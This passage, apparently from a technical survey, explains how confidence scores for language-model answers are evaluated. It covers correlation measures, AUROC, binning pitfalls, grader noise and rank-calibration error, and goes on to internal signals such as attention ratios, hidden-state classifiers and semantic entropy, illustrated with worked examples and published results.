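Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely score and quality follow a straight line. It divides their covariance by the product of their standard deviations:

r = cov(s, q) / (sd(s) × sd(q))

where s is the score and q the quality of an answer. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in quality that the best straight-line prediction from the score explains.

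Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It equals 1 whenever a higher score always means higher quality, even if the relation is curved. Kendall's τ compares answers two at a time. A pair is concordant if the answer with the higher score also has the higher quality, and discordant if it has the lower quality. Without ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are concordant.

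AUROC requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence score, counting ties as half.

Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and F1 values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.82, because F1 rises in equal steps and probability does not. Using the logarithm of the probability as the score raises the Pearson correlation to 1. If the two middle answers swapped F1 values, one of the six pairs would be discordant, and the Spearman correlation would drop to 0.8 and Kendall's τ to 0.67.

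Taking the logarithm of a score preserves the order of the answers, so it can change Pearson correlation but not the other three measures, which depend only on order. Perplexity therefore has the same AUROC as the length-normalised token probability, once its direction is reversed. The product of the token probabilities can have a different AUROC, because converting it to the geometric mean requires a root that depends on each answer's length, which can change their order.

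### A perfect line and a correlation of 0.4

Suppose a score has only two values, and 200 answers divide as follows.

| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 |

This score is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero. The two bin averages lie on the diagonal of the reliability diagram, and the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the bins is 1, as it is for any two points on a rising line.

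Each of the 200 single answers has quality 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The covariance between score and quality is 0.04, and the standard deviations are 0.2 for the score and 0.5 for quality. The correlation is therefore 0.04 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4, so the score explains 16% of the variance in correctness. Spearman correlation and the usual version of Kendall's τ for tied data are also 0.4, because each variable has only two values.

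AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. The chance that the right answer scores 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance of a tie is 0.42, so AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. An operator who showed only the answers scored 0.7 would still show 30 wrong ones and withhold 30 right ones.

Even with more bins, a strong correlation between bin averages can hide a weak one over single answers. Suppose five bins of 100 answers each have accuracies of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, at equally spaced scores. The five points lie on a straight line, so the correlation between bin averages is 1, but the correlation over single answers is only 0.28 and the AUROC is 0.66.

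### Between bins and within bins

The gap between the two correlations follows from a split of the variance. An answer's distance from the overall average quality is its distance from its bin's average plus the distance of that average from the overall one. When these distances are squared and added up over all answers, the cross terms cancel, because the distances from a bin's own average sum to zero. This leaves

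total variance = variance between bins + variance within bins

In the two-bin example, the total variance of 0.25 is the sum of 0.04 between bins and 0.21 within bins. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance between bins is the resolution term in the Brier score decomposition, and the total variance is the uncertainty term.

The share of the variance that lies between bins is the square of the correlation ratio, η:

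η² = variance between bins / total variance

If every answer takes its bin's average score, the correlation over single answers is

r = η × (correlation of the bin averages)

where larger bins count for more. When the averages lie on a rising line, their correlation is 1 and r equals η, which is √0.16 = 0.4 in the example. Averaging removes the variance within bins, so a plot of bin averages gives no idea of η. For right-or-wrong answers, readers can work it out if they know the size of each bin. For F1 they also need the spread within bins.

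The correlation of bin averages also depends on how many answers each bin holds. Suppose quality rises in a straight line with the score, and the correlation over single answers is 0.2. If 1,000 answers are split into 100 equal bins, the bin averages will have a correlation of about 0.54. With ten bins it will be about 0.90, and with 10,000 answers in ten bins, about 0.99. The correlation rises because larger bins leave less random variation in each average, but the score still explains only 4% of the variance in the quality of single answers.

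### Robinson's census example

Sociologists faced this problem when they drew conclusions about people from figures for areas, which were often the only figures they had. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared correlations across areas with correlations across individuals, using 1930 US census data on about 97 million people aged ten and over. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946 across nine regions and 0.773 across the 48 states. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals.

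Foreign-born people were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than native-born people (correlation 0.118), but regions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (correlation −0.619).

Robinson gave an equation that links the two levels. Rearranged, it is

r = ηₓ η_y r_groups + √(1 − ηₓ²) √(1 − η_y²) r_within

where r_groups is the correlation between group averages, r_within is the average correlation inside the groups, and the two correlation ratios measure how much x and y differ between groups. When researchers cut bins by the confidence score itself, the score varies little inside a narrow bin, so ηₓ is close to 1 and the second term almost vanishes. What remains is the formula of the previous section. Binning by score can therefore exaggerate a relation greatly but will rarely reverse it.

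Reversal is a real risk when the groups are question sets or models. A plot of average confidence against average F1, with one point per question set, is the same kind of evidence as Robinson's comparison of regions. It may show that confidence is higher on easier sets, but not that confidence separates good answers from bad ones within any set.

### Pooling questions of unequal difficulty

Pooling answers from different questions can mislead even if the analysis uses individual answers. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over the 20 answers but 0.5 for each question, because all answers to the same question have the same score.

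Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example by Zhou and colleagues, 18 of the 100 pairs do, and all 18 are ties. Of the other 82, the score puts 81 in the right order, so the total is 9 + 81 = 90 out of 100. Most tests have only one answer per question. Then λ is zero, and the test cannot show whether a score reflects the particular answer or only the difficulty of the question.

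In Bulut's analysis of 192,000 solutions to mathematics problems by the model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the text of the solution reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published test that predicted success from the model's internal state early in its reasoning. With the first four tokens, the test reached an AUROC of 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but 0.496 within problems, which is no better than guessing. In a separate test on two small models, predictions from the problem alone reached an AUROC of 0.83, and adding internal signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The margin of error for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.17, and the test used only 17 problems, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

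Zhou and colleagues found a less extreme version of the same pattern with five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. They computed four measures of certainty from token probabilities and averaged each over the whole response. For every combination of model and measure, certainty was better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at picking out the right answers to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

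A score that reflects only how hard a question is can help an operator who has one answer per question and must decide whether to show it, but it doesn't help in choosing between several answers to the same question. Differences between whole question sets are usually of little use for either decision, because the operator normally knows which kind of question the system handles.

Pooling can also rank methods in the wrong order. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for not using pooled AUROC as its main result. Suppose a second score has an AUROC of 0.7 within each of the two questions above, and the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers are the same on both questions. Its pooled AUROC is also 0.7, so it looks worse than the first score, which has a pooled AUROC of 0.9, although only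 the second score separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

The mix of errors has a similar effect. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides wrong answers into two kinds and shows that the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. Suppose that in two models, a score has an AUROC of 0.9 for one kind and 0.6 for the other. Its overall AUROC is 0.75 if a model makes both kinds equally often, but 0.66 if 80% of a model's errors are the harder-to-detect kind.

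The relationship between a score and reliability can also reverse from one group to another. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a score for how consistent answers are with retrieved evidence on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with labelled hallucinations. The direction of the signal differed between Llama models and a group of GPT and Mistral models, and the paper argues that pooling the two groups cancelled it out. But the AUROC was only 0.524 for the Llama models and 0.509 for the others, so pooling could have cancelled only a weak signal.

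### Errors in the quality labels

Grading errors lower a correlation even when they are unrelated to the score. If a grader in the two-bin example flips 10% of its verdicts at random, the low-scored answers appear to be 34% right and the high-scored ones 66%. The correlation falls from 0.4 to 0.32, the share of variance explained from 16% to about 10%, and AUROC from 0.70 to 0.66.

Santilli and colleagues derived the effect on AUROC. Their formula simplifies to

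measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Here both are 0.9, so the distance from 0.5 shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. All scores shrink by the same factor, so their expected order stays the same as long as the grader is better than chance. The differences between them also shrink, however, and a small test set may then no longer detect them.

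This holds only if the errors are unrelated to the score, both among right answers and among wrong ones. Answer length often breaks that condition. Suppose a system writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 70 of each are right. A useless score gives 0.9 to every short answer and 0.6 to every long one, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If a word-overlap grader accepts all 70 right short answers but rejects half of the right long ones, the measured AUROC is 0.68.

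Santilli and colleagues tested for this with eight confidence and uncertainty methods, four models and four question sets, and graded the same answers in seven ways. The grading method changed both the AUROCs of the confidence methods and their ranking. One grading method was ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the same order. This score does not fall as answers get longer, but it agreed less well with human annotators than a language-model judge did. Like containment, it can also mark as correct an answer that lists several guesses.

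In the example, comparing answers only with others of the same length would show that the score is useless, because all scores within each group tie. But such a comparison can also remove real information, since length is a legitimate warning sign if a model tends to write more when it is wrong.

Factors other than length could affect both the confidence score and the grade. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both raise a model's uncertainty and make a right answer less likely to match its reference. They also warn against using the same model to produce the confidence scores and judge the answers, because the scores and judgments could share errors. Zhou and colleagues found that tokens containing digits, punctuation or mathematical symbols had higher average certainty than ordinary words. A date may therefore score higher than a name, and if the grader handles one more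 reliably than the other, that would bias the result.

### Scores in a narrow range

Correlations fall when a test contains only part of the range of scores. In the five-bin example, the correlation was 0.28 and the AUROC 0.66. Among the 200 answers in the top two bins, with accuracies of 60% and 70%, the correlation is 0.10 and the AUROC 0.55, even though the accuracy at each score is unchanged. The range can be narrowed like this if a system has already filtered out low-scored answers, or if a question set contains only easy questions. Correlations from different tests are therefore hard to compare unless the spread of scores is similar.

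Scores can also bunch together because of their scale, for example when most lie between 0.99 and 1. This can lower Pearson correlation, since a straight line fits such scores badly. The other three measures are unaffected as long as the scores are recorded with enough decimal places to stay distinct.

### When the threshold decides the winner

AUROC needs right-or-wrong labels, so using it with token F1 or a similar grade requires a threshold for counting an answer as right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied this threshold for GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA questions, which they graded with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure that accounts for word order. Negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the product of token probabilities, looked worse than the other uncertainty measures at thresholds below 0.2 but was the best of them above 0.8.

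Answer length may be part of the reason, because a strict threshold and the product of token probabilities both penalize long answers, but the test did not isolate its effect. There is no agreed threshold. Santilli and colleagues list published tests that use 0.3 for token F1, 0.5 for ROUGE-L, or a series of values from 0.1 to 1. Liang and colleagues note that papers define correctness differently but still report and compare their results together.

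Spearman and Kendall correlations avoid the problem by using the graded quality directly. Huang and colleagues propose another measure without a threshold, rank-calibration error (RCE). For a confidence score it is

RCE = E | P(reg(C′) ≥ reg(C)) − P(C′ ≥ C) |

where C and C′ are the scores of two randomly chosen answers, and reg(C) is the average quality of answers with score C. The formula compares an answer's place in the order of scores with the place of its expected quality. If a score is in the top 10%, the average quality of answers with that score should be in the top 10% as well.

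In practice, researchers sort the answers by confidence into bins of equal size. For each bin, they compute the share of other bins with at least as high an average confidence and the share with at least as high an average quality, then take the absolute difference between the two shares. RCE is the average of these differences. Five bins with average F1 scores of 0.36, 0.47, 0.53, 0.58 and 0.61, in order of rising confidence, have an RCE of zero. If the top two F1 averages are swapped, each of those bins has a difference of 1/4, and RCE is (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.10.

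Rescaling a score with a strictly increasing function leaves its RCE unchanged, so RCE can compare scores with different ranges. For right-or-wrong answers, Huang and colleagues proved that a score with an RCE of zero becomes perfectly calibrated under one strictly monotone rescaling. They also proved that RCE and ECE can take any combination of values above zero and up to 0.5, so neither predicts the other.

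The measure with the best (lowest) RCE differed between question sets. For Llama-2-chat answers sampled at full temperature and graded with ROUGE-L, negative log-likelihood had an RCE of 0.053 on SQuAD, and a measure of disagreement among sampled answers had 0.179. On Natural Questions, negative log-likelihood had 0.211 and the disagreement measure had 0.035.

RCE's main weakness is that it ignores how far apart the bin averages are. The two-bin example has an RCE of zero, and it would still be zero if the accuracies were 49% and 51% instead of 30% and 70%. The four nearly flat bins that Gao and colleagues reported for CLIMB would also get a perfect result. RCE shows whether average quality rises with the confidence score, but a measure such as Kendall's τ is still needed to show how well the score ranks individual answers. RCE also does not correct for errors in the quality grades, so a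 grader biased by length can distort it.

*Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses both RCE with 20 bins and Pearson correlation, because the factual quality of a long report is a matter of degree. With 20 bins, a score unrelated to quality would have an average RCE of about 0.35 if no two bins had the same average quality.

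### Good ranking with poor calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested a score that ranked answers well but was badly calibrated. After the model answers a question, a second prompt asks whether the answer is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so it comes from token probabilities, not from a number the model writes.

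The division can change the order of the answers because the combined probability differs from answer to answer. For Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.520 for the plain probability of "Yes" to 0.775. For GLM-4-9B, it made almost no difference.

Xie and colleagues ran TriviaQA without retrieved documents and with up to five in the prompt. Each cell of the table gives the result without documents, then with them.

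| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54%, 73% | 0.829, 0.863 | 0.255, 0.158 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73%, 83% | 0.859, 0.835 | 0.181, 0.124 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53%, 70% | 0.775, 0.819 | 0.411, 0.244 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72%, 80% | 0.814, 0.831 | 0.231, 0.148 |
| GLM-4 9B | 61%, 75% | 0.748, 0.768 | 0.315, 0.164 |

Retrieved passages lowered ECE for all five models and raised AUROC for four. Much of the drop in ECE probably came from better answers rather than better self-assessment. For Qwen3 4B, the average confidence score rose from 0.72 to 0.82, and accuracy rose by almost twice as much, which narrowed the gap between them.

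The ten equal-count bins for Qwen3 4B show how good ranking and poor calibration can go together.

| Bin | Score, no passages | Right | Score, with passages | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 17% | 0.000 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 21% | 0.215 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.234 | 24% | 0.995 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.977 | 34% | 1.000 | 69% |
| 5 | 1.000 | 45% | 1.000 | 85% |
| 6 | 1.000 | 59% | 1.000 | 88% |
| 7 | 1.000 | 74% | 1.000 | 93% |
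| 8 | 1.000 | 82% | 1.000 | 95% |
| 9 | 1.000 | 91% | 1.000 | 96% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 94% | 1.000 | 97% |

Without passages, six bins each have an average score that rounds to 1.000, but their accuracy ranges from 45% to 94%. The differences in score that help separate correct from incorrect answers are in the later decimal places. Keeping only three decimals would tie nearly all answers in those six bins and lower the AUROC from 0.83 to about 0.76.

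These figures also give the correlation ratio, η. The variance between bins is about 0.081 and the total variance is 0.248, so η² is 0.33 and η is 0.57. Even with this good ranking, two-thirds of the variance in correctness remains within the bins. The Pearson correlation between correctness and the raw score is lower, at roughly 0.45, because the scores are so bunched together. With passages, η² is 0.36.

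Xie and colleagues attribute the bunching to reinforcement learning, the final training stage of most current models, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 4B cut ECE on TriviaQA to 0.050 without passages and 0.066 with them, and raised AUROC to 0.908 and 0.924. Rescaling the scores without changing their order could have lowered ECE but not raised AUROC. The training examples, which included examples of self-assessment, came from the same seven tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

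The evidence that reinforcement learning damages calibration is weaker. Another round of reinforcement learning lowered average ECE over the seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.135 and left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.809 compared with 0.806. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment had no baseline without it.

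Bunched scores make it harder for an operator to set a threshold. In another test on TriviaQA, the system first answered without passages, retrieved documents if the score was below a threshold, and kept whichever answer scored higher. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval from 25% to only 31% with the original model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% with the fine-tuned model. Because the original model's scores rank answers well, an operator could also set the threshold at a percentile, so that the lowest-scoring 40% of answers trigger retrieval, for example. The software would need to keep enough decimal places to distinguish the scores.

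## Confidence signals inside the model

Most of the scores tested so far come from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token at the end of its computation. Earlier steps produce attention weights and hidden states, which can also yield confidence scores. These internal values contain more information than token probabilities, but extracting it usually takes labelled training data, and the gain is sometimes small.

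### From prompt to next token

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, converts each token of the prompt into a vector of several thousand numbers, the token's hidden state. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer adds to it. Slightly simplified from Liang and colleagues, layer ℓ computes

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention updates + feed-forward update

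where h is the hidden state. The attention updates come from attention heads, of which this model has 32 in every layer. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes its update from a weighted average of their hidden states. Information from a retrieved passage can reach the answer only by this route. The feed-forward network processes each token's hidden state separately and is the main source of knowledge stored during training.

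After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Liang and colleagues distinguish four points in this process where a method can observe uncertainty:

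- component updates, meaning what each head or feed-forward network adds to the hidden state, together with the attention weights behind it;
- hidden states;
- token probabilities;
- the meanings of possible answers, whatever their wording.

Each of these four points determines the next, but some information is lost at every step. Adding up the component updates gives the hidden state, but the sum no longer shows which head contributed what. The model then rescales the hidden state, discarding the vector's length, before converting it into probabilities. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. Liang and colleagues conclude that the four points can be ranked by how much information they carry, from component updates with the most to meanings with the least.

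Measurements at different points can give different pictures of a model's uncertainty, as two questions put to a small Qwen model show. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers all had the same wrong result, so their meanings suggested little uncertainty, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, although the answers all expressed the same position.

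### Testing the order

A signal that contains more information may not produce a better confidence score, because a classifier may be unable to extract that information. Liang and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict whether answers were correct. They started with features from the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 sampled ones, then added features from the other three points in turn. The table shows the AUROC for two of their three models.

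| Features | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.922 |
| + token probabilities | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.884 | 0.929 |
| + hidden states | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| + component updates | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.960 |

AUROC followed the expected order in six of the nine combinations of model and question set, and deviated from it by at most 0.005 in the other three. Adding all three kinds of features raised AUROC by 0.004 to 0.039. The gain was smallest on MMLU, where every answer is a single letter.

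The experiment is a weak test of the order, because adding features to a classifier should rarely make it much worse. It also doesn't show how well hidden states or token probabilities do without the 20 extra answers, which is the comparison that matters most to an operator for whom generating them is impractical. The more useful result is that hidden states helped most with wrong answers that had high token probabilities. A score based on token probabilities would miss these errors.

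### Lowest probability, perplexity and entropy

The simplest internal scores use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Their geometric mean can hide a single doubtful token in a long sentence. If six tokens have a probability of 0.98 and a date has 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.86. The lowest token probability, 0.4, identifies the date as the doubtful token. However, the lowest probability can also come from a harmless choice of wording, such as whether to begin with "The" or "It", and longer answers are more likely to include such a choice.

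Written out, perplexity (the reciprocal of the geometric mean) is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability of token t and n is the number of tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, perplexity is 1.41. This is the uncertainty of a model that chooses evenly among 1.41 tokens at each step.

Entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model did not choose. At one position in the answer it is

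H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "Old" a probability of 0.5. If the other half belongs to a single rival, "Etihad", entropy is 0.69. If it is spread evenly over 50 tokens, entropy is 2.65. The probability of the chosen token is the same in both cases, but in the first the model has narrowed the question down to two candidates. Averaging entropy over all positions gives a score for the answer.

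### Semantic entropy

None of these measures can separate doubt about the facts from freedom in wording. Semantic entropy addresses this by comparing whole answers. The system answers the same question several times with random sampling, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of sampled answers in group c. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model checks. A variant weights each answer by its probability instead of counting them equally.

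Suppose ten samples contain "Old Trafford" three times, "The stadium is Old Trafford" three times, "Etihad Stadium" three times and "Wembley" once. Entropy over the four wordings is 1.31. Combining the two versions of "Old Trafford" leaves groups of six, three and one, with a semantic entropy of 0.90. It would be zero if all ten samples named Old Trafford.

Semantic entropy would also be zero if all ten answers named the same wrong stadium, so it cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. Small samples can also miss rare meanings. A meaning with a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer will be missing from all ten 60% of the time, and Liang and colleagues cite work showing that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low for this reason. Even so, semantic entropy captured most of what their trained classifier could learn from the meanings of the sampled answers, and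 it needed no labelled data.

### Attention on the retrieved passages

Attention weights are an obvious place to look for signs of faithfulness, since they determine how much each passage contributes to each token of the answer. The lookback ratio compares a head's attention on the prompt with its attention on the answer written so far:

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(output))

where A is the average attention weight per token. Because of this averaging, the ratio is not the plain share of attention that the context receives. If a head puts 80% of its attention on a 1,000-token prompt and 20% on the first 20 tokens of the answer, the averages are 0.0008 and 0.01, and the ratio is only 0.07.

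In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on lookback ratios from Llama 3 8B. The model answered questions from Natural Questions and the 12 question sets of RAGBench, a collection of RAG tests from different fields. Each prompt contained up to ten passages that had passed a statistical filter.

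One version of the classifier computes a separate ratio for each passage and leaves out attention on the instruction and the question. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and ten passages, this gives 10,240 inputs. The other version uses one ratio per head for the entire prompt, which gives 1,024 inputs. Both average the ratios over the answer's tokens and combine them by logistic regression, a weighted sum mapped to a value between 0 and 1. GPT-3.5 labeled the training answers as consistent or not.

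Geissler and colleagues divided the question sets into four groups and trained a classifier on each. On new questions from the same group, the best AUROC was 0.77 for the passage version and 0.82 for the whole-prompt version. On questions from other groups, performance fell by up to 16%. An AUROC is not a detection rate, although the abstract describes the 0.77 as a 77% chance of detecting an inconsistent answer. The share of inconsistent answers the classifier would catch depends on the threshold, and the paper does not report that share.

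Geissler and colleagues recommend the passage version despite its lower AUROC. They argue that attention on the instruction and question lets a classifier learn shortcuts, for example that financial questions often get wrong answers. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. A shortcut tied to one field should fail on others, but the whole-prompt version had its largest advantage on question sets outside its training group.

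Overfitting could be part of the explanation, because the passage version has ten times as many inputs and did slightly better on its training data. But it is unlikely to be all of it, because AUROC still did not exceed 0.77 when the researchers averaged the ratios over the passages and left out the instruction and question. Attention on the instruction and question therefore seems to contain information about reliability. A system called AttnComp uses attention on the instruction as a confidence score.

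### Classifiers on hidden states

A classifier can also use hidden states directly. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a RAG system that helps customer-support staff at the bank Capital One find procedures in about 8,500 internal documents. After Llama 3.1 8B has written an answer, the system runs the instruction, question, passages and answer through the model again and records the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer. A small recurrent network processes these states in token order and produces a score between 0 and 1.

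The training labels began as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from support staff. Subject experts then reviewed a sample of the answers for correctness, completeness and support in the passages. Training rewarded correct predictions and penalised any gap between average confidence and accuracy in each small batch of examples. This penalty raised AUROC from 0.741 to 0.772. A score based on token probabilities reached 0.663, and a commercial model that checks answers against their sources reached 0.590, or 0.634 after further training.

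Without a filter, 90% of the system's answers were right. With a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the displayed answers were right, but the system withheld 29.9% of all answers. For every 100 answers, it withheld roughly 23 right ones and 7 wrong ones. When the score came from layer 16 instead of layer 32, 97% of the displayed answers were right and the system withheld 31.3% of all answers. Using layer 16 also cut the average time needed for the score from 206 to 127 milliseconds, because the second run could stop halfway through the model.

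Huang and colleagues describe their inputs as feed-forward activations, but their formula uses the hidden state of the whole layer. They attribute the classifier's advantage over token probabilities to information lost when the hidden state is converted to probabilities. In this model, that conversion turns 4,096 numbers into about 128,000, and Liang and colleagues note that researchers often assume it preserves the rescaled hidden state. Keeping only the chosen token's probability loses far more information. The classifier was also trained on expert labels from the same company, which an ordinary token-probability score does not use. The comparison therefore shows that the trained system worked better, but not how much of the gain came from the hidden states. Outside researchers cannot repeat the test because the data are confidential.

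In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared several internal signals under the same conditions, using six open models that answered without retrieved documents. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether each answer was right. One classifier used the hidden state of the first answer token. Another used the "logit lens", which converts the hidden state after every layer into a token distribution, a step the model normally performs only after the last layer. From these distributions, the researchers computed features such as entropy and the rank of the chosen token.

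On TriviaQA, the logit-lens features reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for hidden states. They also did better in five of six cases on MMLU. The comparison was unequal, so hidden states may still contain more information. The logit-lens classifier used every layer and token position, while the hidden-state classifier used the best single layer at one position. A random forest may also perform worse with thousands of raw numbers than with a single entropy value that summarises them.

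The paper's main result is that the first token's hidden state predicts whether an answer is correct with about 75% accuracy. On TriviaQA, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. The hidden state beat this baseline by 21 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B (78% against 57%) but by only 5 for Gemma 2 9B (79% against 74%).

### Stored knowledge against retrieved context

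The classifiers described so far learn whatever separates good answers from bad ones. The ReDeEP method is instead based on a theory that RAG answers become unfaithful when feed-forward networks in later layers add too much stored knowledge and attention heads bring in too little from the passages. It measures these two influences separately. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence-level version of ReDeEP's scores.

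The external context score belongs to one attention head. For each sentence r in the answer, the method finds c, the part of the context on which the head concentrates most, and computes

external context score = cos(e(r), e(c))

where e converts text into a vector that represents its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 for similar meanings. A high score means that the sentence resembles the text that received the head's attention.

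The parametric knowledge score belongs to one feed-forward network. It applies the logit lens to the hidden state before and after the network's update and measures how far the two token distributions differ:

parametric knowledge score = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here p and q are the distributions before and after, m is their average, and KL(p ‖ m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ). The result is zero if the update changes nothing and at most 0.69. If an update changes the probabilities of two candidate tokens from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.10. A sentence's score is the average over its tokens.

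Tan and colleagues computed both scores in Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, for its answers to questions about company reports. Unfaithful sentences had lower context scores and, in later layers, higher knowledge scores, as the theory predicts. A classifier trained on 7,799 sentences combined the scores, and the system flagged an answer if any of its sentences looked unfaithful. The system caught 90% of the unfaithful answers, but 36% of its alarms were false. GPT-5, used as a judge, caught 93% with 23% false alarms.

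The researchers also ran answers written by GPT-4.1 mini through Qwen3 0.6B and computed the scores from Qwen3. The classifier caught 94% of the unfaithful answers with 37% false alarms, while GPT-5 caught 66% with 8% false alarms. Both tests may be easier than real use, because the labels came from automatic detectors and the researchers kept only answers on which at least two detectors agreed.

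Liu and colleagues used the same two scores to tell good passages from bad ones. They subtracted a rescaled knowledge score from the context score, then compared the difference for a correct passage and for a copy in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. On average across four models, the difference was larger for the correct passage on 79% of TriviaQA questions. The models' stated confidence was higher with the correct passage on only about 20%, but ties counted as failures, and a model may state the same number for both. The test always compared two passages for the same question. In use, a system has one set of passages and needs a threshold that works across questions, which is harder.

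The theory behind ReDeEP may not hold for all errors. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the sources cited in long reports by two Llama models supported the sentences that cited them. Correct citations came with larger feed-forward updates than wrong ones, and the researchers suggest that stored knowledge can confirm what the model finds in its sources. ReDeEP's scores separated correct from wrong citations with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model and classifier. Perplexity, which needs no training, reached 0.64 for the smaller model and 0.67 for the larger, and beat ReDeEP's scores in five of six comparisons.

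Dassen and colleagues reached 0.68 to 0.74 with four scores of their own. These measure the size of the feed-forward updates, the match between a citation and the sources that receive attention, attention on the first token of the prompt, and the alignment between attention and feed-forward updates. The alignment score was higher for correct citations in the 3-billion-parameter model but lower in the most accurate classifier for the 8-billion-parameter model. The study used only 301 citations from the smaller model and 572 from the larger, and it measured feed-forward influence differently from ReDeEP. The results are a reason not to treat a strong contribution from stored knowledge as a sign of error in itself, though they do not refute ReDeEP for ordinary answers.

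### Confidence stated in words

A model's stated confidence is part of its output, so it can depend on how the prompt asks for it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where these statements come from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions without retrieved documents.

Researchers found that the model forms an estimate of its confidence just after the answer, before it has to state one. In one experiment, they replaced the hidden state at the line break after an answer with the hidden state from a question on which the model had stated low confidence. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, and so did swaps one token later.

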